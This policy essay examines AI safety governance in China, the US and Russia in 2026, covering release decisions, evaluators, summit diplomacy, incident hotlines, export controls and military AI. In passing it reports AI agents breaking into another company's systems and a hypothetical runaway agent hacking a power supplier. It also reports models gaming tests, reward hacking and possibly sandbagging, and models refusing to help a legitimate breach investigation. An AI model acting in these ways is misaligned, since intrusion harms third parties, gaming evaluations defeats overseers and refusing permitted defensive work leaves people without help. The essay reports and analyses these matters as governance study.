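Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not release its weights at once. It limited the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners and published a list of 2,436 flaws that the model had found in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

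The delay gives the maintainers of those projects time to repair the flaws before everyone has the model. It is also good publicity, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release immediately is advertising the model's capability. The same suspicion about publicity applies to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The protection is also temporary. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people modify the model once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

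Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This restriction might last longer than safeguards, because restoring knowledge that a model never learned takes more work than removing safeguards and requires suitable data.

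Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement over it. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, and no developer would want to remove that. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Concordia AI reported in mid-October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. A department costs money and gives safety staff a place in the company, but it is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than a delayed release. The evidence would be stronger if ByteDance reported that the department had stopped or changed a product.

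Z.ai and Moonshot both concentrated on hacking, the danger their customers can see most easily and the one the US government acted on in June. Neither company's decision does much about a model that resists its operators. Concordia AI has described how DeepSeek tries to keep agents from reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended task. This work is closer to the problem of controlling a model, though developers also need it to make a useful product.

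### The Chinese argument over open weights

Chinese developers have restricted some models but still release others openly. On 16 July, Moonshot published Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day Xi Jinping urged his audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

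Supporters of publishing models have a good recent example. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but leading American models refused because of their safeguards. It used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai argues that attackers will have powerful tools anyway, so defenders need an "open shield". Publishing a model helps defenders if they can find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, but many organisations take months to install a repair.

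Open models also benefit the Chinese state. Foreign companies build Alibaba's Qwen models into their products, which spreads Chinese technology and may improve China's reputation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help the domestic chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Researchers at Tsinghua University have discussed whether such models are what Tsinghua CISS calls "global public goods", and what new security risks they create when they can work as agents.

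The commercial case for open release is less clear. A free model can make an unknown laboratory famous, but training it is expensive. Moonshot technicians told a visitor in May that their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ByteDance releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also says it is uncertain whether the companies' ways of earning money from open models will last. If a laboratory closes its next model, it may therefore have commercial reasons as well as safety ones.

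Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, think that open models do not urgently need regulation yet but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They point out that China has no adequate way to assess open models, track their spread or look for hidden back doors in foreign ones. They propose a permanent assessment centre and three levels of control, depending on how capable a model is and how far it could spread.

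Chinese officials have so far tolerated the release of very capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they did not consider publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable for those three models, but it does not show how closely officials examined them before release. Jamestown Foundation sees signs that Beijing may introduce tiered rules, which would fit the Tongji proposal.

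The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October would affect open models only lightly. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DigiChina's forum noted that when reports of possible curbs first appeared in July, it was unclear whether officials were worried about safety or about rivals acquiring Chinese technology. Export rules are better suited to keeping technology from rivals than to ensuring safety, since a dangerous model can also do harm inside China.

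### Sber and Yandex

There is much less to compare in Russia. METR lists no safety policy from Sber or Yandex, and the Shanghai laboratory tested neither GigaChat nor YandexGPT. The two companies may still test their models privately, or publish in a form that METR does not count as a frontier safety policy.

The Russian state is preparing its own checks for sovereign and national models, but a developer could pass them without showing whether its model helps people make weapons or whether an operator can reliably shut it down. Sber and Yandex also have less reason than OpenAI to publish results on either question, because Russia has no law like California's.

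### Who does the testing

Most of the testers have some stake in the results. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory in Shanghai competes with developers it tests, has also chaired TC260's working group on AI safety standards since March 2026. Concordia AI monitors developers but also works with them. In November it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open models, with five contributors from its own staff and three from Z.ai. Z.ai's help is valuable because the company has experience with staged releases. But that help could also make Concordia AI more reluctant to criticise Z.ai, so Wagner's praise for GLM-5.3 deserves a little caution.

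American evaluators have similar problems. METR can study a company's internal agents only if the company gives it access, and the two must agree on what to leave out of the published report. The Future of Life Institute is more independent but has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk. For its July index, it asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. A developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing would therefore score badly. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and neither did two Western ones, xAI and Mistral.

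Even an independent tester with full access may get a misleading result. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could therefore appear safe in tests but behave differently once customers use it. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory tried to detect deliberate underperformance, but a sufficiently capable model might escape detection. Reports of incidents in actual use partly address this problem, and American developers publish more of them than Chinese or Russian developers do.

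## Summits, dialogues and international bodies

Governments also show their priorities through whom they meet about AI, which officials they send and what they put in writing. After a first round in May 2024, American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risk for more than two years. Their presidents revived the subject in May 2026 and had discussed it at three meetings by the end of November. Russia mostly did not take part in these talks.

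### From Bletchley Park to Beijing

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no duties, but both governments accepted this language long before AI agents started breaking into other companies' systems. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused to.

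The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included technology specialists. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, supported by the CAC, the industry ministry and others. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans treated AI as a national security problem. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about limits on chip exports. Each government then published its own readout, or summary, of the meeting, and they issued no joint statement.

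Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* records that China and the US agreed later in 2024 to hold a second round, but it did not take place. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After that, official discussion of AI risk stopped. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the collapse of the Geneva channel mainly to its staffing, since generalists ran it and the agencies that understood frontier models had little part in it. The Trump administration's lack of interest probably mattered at least as much, as its officials spent their time with the Chinese on chips.

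Academics and former officials kept talking. In November 2025 more than 30 of them met in Dubai to discuss how to grade AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Clarifying the phrase is useful because the Chinese term covers many kinds of events. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student essay from China Focus, argues that joint research on AI governance increased while official cooperation broke down. A researcher who looked only at government meetings in 2025 would therefore have underestimated how much Chinese and American specialists were discussing these dangers.

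Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no such announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was keener and said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. The Next Web pointed out that the governments had not said on the record what their "standard guardrails" would cover. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin for four months.

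### The Washington summit of September 2026

Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described their discussion as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Talks on AI had moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations largely lacked. But the US Treasury has little experience of AI, and negotiators who also deal with tariffs and soybeans may be tempted to make concessions on one subject in return for gains on another.

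The Americans proposed a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of national security incidents. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* quotes Bessent calling for "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers". He had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. But Trump immediately told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while his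 country led by "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), explained the modest result by saying that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. A shared danger is not enough to produce joint action, because each government must also consider what it would lose if it held back and the other did not.

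The agreement resembled the American proposal more than China's usual position, which favours broad rules made by many countries. A foreign journalist raised this with the spokesman Guo Jiakun on 28 September and asked whether China was changing its approach. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not say whether China's approach was changing. China probably sees no conflict between the two, since a warning channel with Washington requires little of it and does not stop it from promoting wider rules elsewhere.

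### Reading two readouts side by side

Both governments published an account of the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) gives the White House's version of the AI outcomes, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| Regular talks | "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
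| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The points in the first three rows are fairly reliable because two governments with different interests described them in nearly the same way, and either could have embarrassed the other by denying them.

The last row needs more care because China did not say it would use the new name. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to" the American position and respects the wording, which is how a diplomat describes somebody else's term. The ministry did not contradict Trump either, as that would have disrupted the end of a state visit.

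In November, Bessent was still speaking of "superintelligence", while Chinese accounts of Xi's next meeting with Trump still used "artificial intelligence". Most likely, Trump explained his preference, Xi politely did not object, and the White House reported this as an agreement.

After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent may be reporting the conversation accurately, but until China confirms it, outsiders have only one side's word for the agreement. The same caution applies to claims in a Chinese readout that the White House has not confirmed.

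### What counts as an incident?

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the new arrangements. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command.

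Such a misunderstanding could arise if an AI agent built by an American company broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier without anyone telling it to. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American machines and might take it for an attack by the US government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who raised a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered a hotline a step in the right direction. An American official could call at once to explain that the agent had escaped and that engineers were shutting it down.

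The governments have published very little about how this would work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A narrow definition would leave out many dangerous accidents, while a broad one could overwhelm officials with reports of ordinary hacking. The governments also haven't said publicly what either of them must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

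A government also can't report an accident that it doesn't know about. OpenAI took five days to come forward after the Hugging Face break-in became public. If the victim had been Chinese, an American official with a working hotline might have had nothing to report for most of a week. The hotline's usefulness will therefore depend partly on how quickly domestic rules require companies to inform their own governments.

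The official who receives the call must also believe the caller. The two countries accuse each other of hacking, and a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to blame a runaway AI agent. Officials could support such a claim with technical records, but those records might also reveal how the company's system works, which Trump has said he does not want to share.

### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

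Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its readout, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but the governments announced no breakthrough.

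At the APEC summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence. He described the technology as "almost completely good" but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his approach with Xi's. The two leaders clearly differ on global rules, but they are closer on what they have accepted. Trump has agreed to a warning channel and a dialogue, and Xi has not publicly offered to accept any limit on Chinese models in return for a limit on American ones.

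It is unclear whether the working-level dialogue promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants, but the report does not establish that they met. Part of the confusion is that Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and some news reports called the summit the occasion for AI safety talks. An official could therefore claim that the November exchange had happened even if no technical specialists met. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

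Agreements between these governments can take a long time to complete. In September they also said they would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. By early December it was still unfinished because officials in Washington disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Reasons to talk other than safety

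A government may join talks on AI safety for reasons besides worry about AI. Former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. China also gains a calmer relationship with its largest rival and public recognition as one of two AI powers. Keeping strong models from terrorists protects everybody, but it would also suit companies that do not want competitors to copy their products.

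Attendance is therefore weak evidence of concern about safety. A promise that could hurt the government making it would be stronger evidence. If China or the United States warned the other about an accident at one of its own companies before anyone else had noticed, it would be admitting a failure and exposing a weakness. A government that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to do that.

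A lack of results is also poor evidence of indifference. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know how to test models are usually not the people with the power to make decisions. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, knows more about frontier models than any other American agency, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. In China, no single agency has clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so American testers would not know whom to work with.

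A shortage of experts can partly explain why a meeting of presidents leads to little. But it did not force Trump to say that he would rather not share, and both presidents could have named the officials responsible for the channel if they had considered it urgent.

Asia Society expects progress to take at least one to two years and to begin with dangers both governments already recognise. Cybersecurity is an obvious but awkward place to start, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Biological and nuclear misuse may be easier. The US Energy Department and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, TC260 lists the same dangers in its Framework, and neither government wants a third party to obtain such weapons.

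### Export controls while the talks continue

While discussing shared dangers, both governments have kept trying to deny each other important technology. American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips cover ten Chinese buyers and cap sales to China at half of Nvidia's sales in the United States. China still cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they qualify for an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

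China threatened countermeasures but avoided immediate escalation. It had suspended a ban on selling American buyers gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, and it extended that suspension. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the extension lasts only two months, until 27 January 2027, and China still bars the American military from buying these metals. Beijing can therefore cut off other American buyers again at short notice.

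Chinese officials raised chip controls during the AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in September 2026. China's readout from Shenzhen did not mention chips either. Separating the two subjects makes it easier to keep talking, but it leaves the dispute that matters most to Chinese developers out of the dialogue.

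Export controls are better evidence of priorities than speeches because they cost money. Nvidia loses sales and Chinese mining companies lose customers, and the US and Chinese governments accept these losses to limit a rival. Neither government has accepted comparable losses in an agreement on AI safety. So far, both have evidently put relative strength ahead of joint protection against accidents.

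Either government could still be concerned about safety despite the chip controls. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports Bessent's argument that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace but also warned about what would happen if Chinese companies pulled ahead. Someone who sincerely fears AI could support chip controls for this reason, but so could someone who simply wants to win, so support for the controls is little evidence of either motive. Trump weakened the safety argument when he suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That policy would protect an American lead without permanently keeping powerful chips out of China.

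### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries founded it in Shanghai in July 2026, during the conference at which Xi gave his keynote speech. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation outside the United Nations system, according to Caixin Global, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Its stated purpose is to strengthen cooperation on AI and its global governance.

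Supporters can present WAICO as a public good because most countries have very little access to the computing power behind modern AI. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States installed about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity and China about 10%, leaving 18% for everyone else, according to Epoch AI figures in Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). Stephen Jackson, the UN's senior representative in China, warned that this could open a "colossal" gap between two leading countries and the other 191 UN members. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Guterres praised China's open models as valuable to the world. Such offers are practical help for a government with few engineers and no large data centre, whatever China's motives.

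Another interpretation is that China is using WAICO to gain influence. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes the organisation as a sign of China's growing confidence in promoting non-Western ideas of governance, especially to developing countries. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and members that train their officials in China and build on Chinese models may come to prefer Chinese standards. The American technologists and former officials who used to attend the Shanghai conference stayed away in 2026, so few Americans were there to offer an alternative.

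Both readings can be true, since a country can help others and gain influence by doing so, as the United States has long done with foreign aid. How WAICO makes decisions would be better evidence. It will look more like a shared institution if smaller members can shape its standards against China's wishes, but the sceptics will have a stronger case if those members can only accept what Chinese agencies propose. Thome noted in August that little was yet known about how the organisation would work.

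WAICO is weak evidence of concern about dangerous AI. The leaders who spoke in Shanghai mostly wanted other things from it. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. Xi did speak about keeping AI safe and controllable, but 5,000 training places do not address risks such as a model deceiving its testers.

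The United States has also been gathering partners, and in November it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. The Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles around it, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Her criticism is partly fair, since the agreement leaves out most of the world. But WAICO also lacks most of the countries that build advanced AI, and Mao's principle would be more convincing if China applied it to its own export controls.

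### Russia's AI diplomacy

Russia prefers forums in which Western governments do not set the agenda. It is a founding member of WAICO. In December 2024, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would develop AI with partners from BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes Brazil, India and China. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. China also holds this position, and it suits Russia because other countries cannot easily exclude Russia from a UN process.

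Russia does not support every UN discussion of AI, though. When the Security Council held its first meeting on the subject in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should discuss it at all and said specialised bodies were a better place to do so. Russia evidently prefers bodies where it has a say and where discussion does not quickly lead to limits on its own conduct.

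Russia did not sign the declarations at Bletchley Park or in Paris. Western governments have avoided high-level contact with Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and would probably have kept it out of those meetings whatever it thought about AI. The missing signatures are therefore almost no evidence of how seriously Russian officials take AI risk, and they do not show that Russia rejected the wording China accepted by signing.

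Russian officials who discuss AI with foreigners tend to talk about investment. Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev said on 27 November that Chinese and "even" American colleagues were interested in joint AI projects, including data centres, according to Prime's *Россия видит интерес США и Китая к совместным проектам в сфере ИИ* (2026). Dmitriev's job is to attract foreign money, and Ukrainian drones had destroyed or damaged several Russian data centres the month before, so his remark is better evidence of Russia's needs than of American plans to build there. He also wanted Russian models to remain among the most competitive, which fits Putin's policy of avoiding dependence on foreigners.

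In November, Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, which gave him an unusual chance to raise the dangers of AI with both of the leading AI powers. TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model* reports that this was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format and that it produced a declaration on peace. The Korea Times lists four subjects of their joint statement, none of them AI: reform of the United Nations, the reduction of nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

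## Military AI in statements and in use

American, Chinese and Russian officials all say that people should stay in control of weapons that use AI. They mean different things by control, and all three countries are buying systems that leave people fewer decisions or less time to make them. Outsiders can easily read these statements, but they learn about the weapons mainly from leaks, contracts and what armies and manufacturers choose to show.

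### Russia: automation and "intellectualisation"

Russian military writers distinguish automation (*avtomatizatsiya*) from "intellectualisation" (*intellektualizatsiya*), as Zysk (2023), of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, explains in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*. Automation covers weapons that follow a program, obey a remote operator or do some tasks on their own. Intellectualisation adds machine learning, so a weapon can adapt and make decisions in fast-changing situations, much as a person would.

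Russia has long experience with automation. The 1983 Granit anti-ship missile carried a computer that ran simple AI algorithms. A large radar station near Moscow detects incoming warheads automatically and passes the data to missile defences. Russia is less advanced in machine learning, so a Russian official who boasts of an "AI weapon" may mean something close to a Soviet design.

Russian leaders admit that matching NATO weapon for weapon would take a long time, and they hope AI will narrow the gap sooner. In 2021 Vladimir Putin said AI could greatly improve hypersonic missiles, lasers and robots. Russian leaders also pursue military AI because they fear that an enemy with better AI could win a conflict before it officially began, or upset the nuclear balance.

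American officials reason in a similar way. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023), by Anna Nadibaidze and a co-author, compares official American texts from 2014 to 2023 with Russian ones from 2017 to 2023. It concludes that each side portrayed the other's AI as a threat, and that this fed a cycle of misperception. The paper covers only what officials said, so it cannot show how dangerous either side's weapons were.

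The war in Ukraine has made military AI more urgent for Russia. Putin concluded that the most effective weapons work fast and almost automatically, and he wanted every soldier to have access to information from drones. Russian authorities have not explained in detail what they learned from the fighting, so Zysk infers their priorities partly from what they fund.

More recently, the defence ministry created a service that gives recordings of drones in combat to companies that develop drones. The companies use them to train neural networks for military purposes, and more than 40 organisations have joined, according to the Russian broadcaster Moskva 24. A network needs many such examples to learn to recognise a tank under trees. A weapon that only followed fixed rules would have little use for them, so the service is good evidence that Russia is working on intellectualisation. It does not show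 whether the networks perform well, or whether they will choose targets or only steer a drone towards a target that its operator has already chosen.

In his AI Journey speech on 26 November 2026, Putin said that AI could do military damage and that more autonomous systems and the spread of AI agents were increasing the risk. Russia's defence ministry is itself helping companies with autonomous systems.

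Officially, Russia considers it unacceptable to lose meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. But its diplomats argue that nobody can define "meaningful" without politicising the matter. In 2022 they told the United Nations that such weapons have advantages over soldiers because they do not feel panic, prejudice or a desire for revenge, and that their greater accuracy could spare civilians. Zysk finds this argument hard to take seriously from a government whose forces have systematically attacked civilians in Ukraine. Russia's code of AI ethics is voluntary and applies only to civilian systems.

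### China: promises of restraint and a thin record

Chinese officials have called for restraint in military AI for years. In 2021 China's arms-control ambassador, Li Song, said that countries, "especially great powers", should hold back in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 went further by calling for weapon systems to be kept under human control, as Concordia AI reports. It also called for quality checks on military AI and plans for dealing with accidents, and repeated that China wants to avoid an AI arms race.

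These appeals also serve China's interests, because a country that thinks it is behind benefits when the leader shows restraint. At a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, China's representative opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", according to iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. The remark was evidently aimed at the United States.

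The principles are also very general. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian*, the disarmament ambassador, Shen (2025), listed three for military AI: to be prudent and responsible, to put people first and to work through multilateral bodies. None of the three specifies which decisions a machine may not make.

Chinese diplomats were more precise in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but they defined these weapons very narrowly. To meet their definition, a weapon must act without any human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once it has started, and be able to learn to do things that people did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A ban would have required China to give up almost nothing and would not have applied to most real systems.

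Chinese military writing is more ambitious about AI than Chinese diplomacy is. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Other Chinese defence experts worry about technical obstacles and the risks of using AI in war, as Sam Bresnick of CSET found when he reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Officers and engineers write such articles to argue a case, sometimes for a bigger budget, so neither their enthusiasm nor their doubts are official doctrine.

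Procurement records are better evidence of what a military does than its statements are, because a signed contract commits money. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy searched more than 66,000 records published in 2020 by Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, including autonomous vehicles and target-recognition software. However, secret purchases do not appear in public records, and a contract for target-recognition software seldom reveals whether a person must approve a strike. The records are also six years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

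Observers disagree about basic facts. Many of the experts Bresnick read thought that China faced serious obstacles, while *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes China as "way ahead" in some areas of capability. Both views could be right, since they date from different times and concern different technologies. There is too little public information to tell whether the Chinese armed forces keep the promise of human control.

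### The United States: Maven and a new command

Pentagon guidelines call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but do not require a person to approve every attack. When American diplomats promoted the phrase in The Hague, Human Rights Watch challenged them to define "appropriate".

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best public evidence of what the policy permits. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps officers find and select targets. Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in one day, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

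That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that checking each target, because many teams can work at once and planners had probably chosen some targets before the war. But at that pace each target is likely to get less scrutiny than in a slower campaign, even if a person formally approves every strike.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials told reporters they blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says nothing shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Either side could be right about the software. Old information can lead to deadly strikes without any AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. The Pentagon's findings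 could settle much of this, but it had not released them by late November.

Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time, although Trump had ordered federal agencies that month to stop using the company's products. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. He was therefore describing how the system is supposed to work and could not vouch for what happened in this case.

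The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. The command is due to start work on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon evidently expects to use such weapons in large numbers. The plan for the command does not settle how much those weapons may do without a person, and the rule about "appropriate" judgment would allow a wide range of answers.

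As far as outsiders can tell, American conduct in Iran is broadly consistent with American statements on military AI, partly because those statements are so loosely worded. A policy that required officers to have enough time and information to reject a target would be easier to violate, and outsiders could learn more about a government that adopted it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Both governments included the promise in their readouts, so there is better evidence for it than for Scott Bessent's later claim about all military decisions.

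The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the work that comes before it, such as detecting a launch or judging whether a warning is real. A president could keep the promise and still order a launch because an AI system had mistaken something harmless for a missile. Both governments gave up little by making the promise, since few leaders would want to hand this decision to a machine, and neither can check whether the other keeps it. Still, it gives Chinese and American officials agreed wording to build on.

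Russia was not part of the agreement. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, had invited China and Russia to make such a commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. As far as outsiders know, Russia has not publicly made an equivalent one. Its general position on autonomous weapons is that people must keep control but each state decides how, which would let Russia choose its own arrangements here too.

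Russia also inherited Perimetr, a Soviet system meant to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Zysk classes it as automation, not intellectualisation. Published accounts differ on how much it can do without people. Russia has no reason to clear this up, because an enemy is less likely to strike first if it is unsure whether doing so would prevent retaliation.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

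Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

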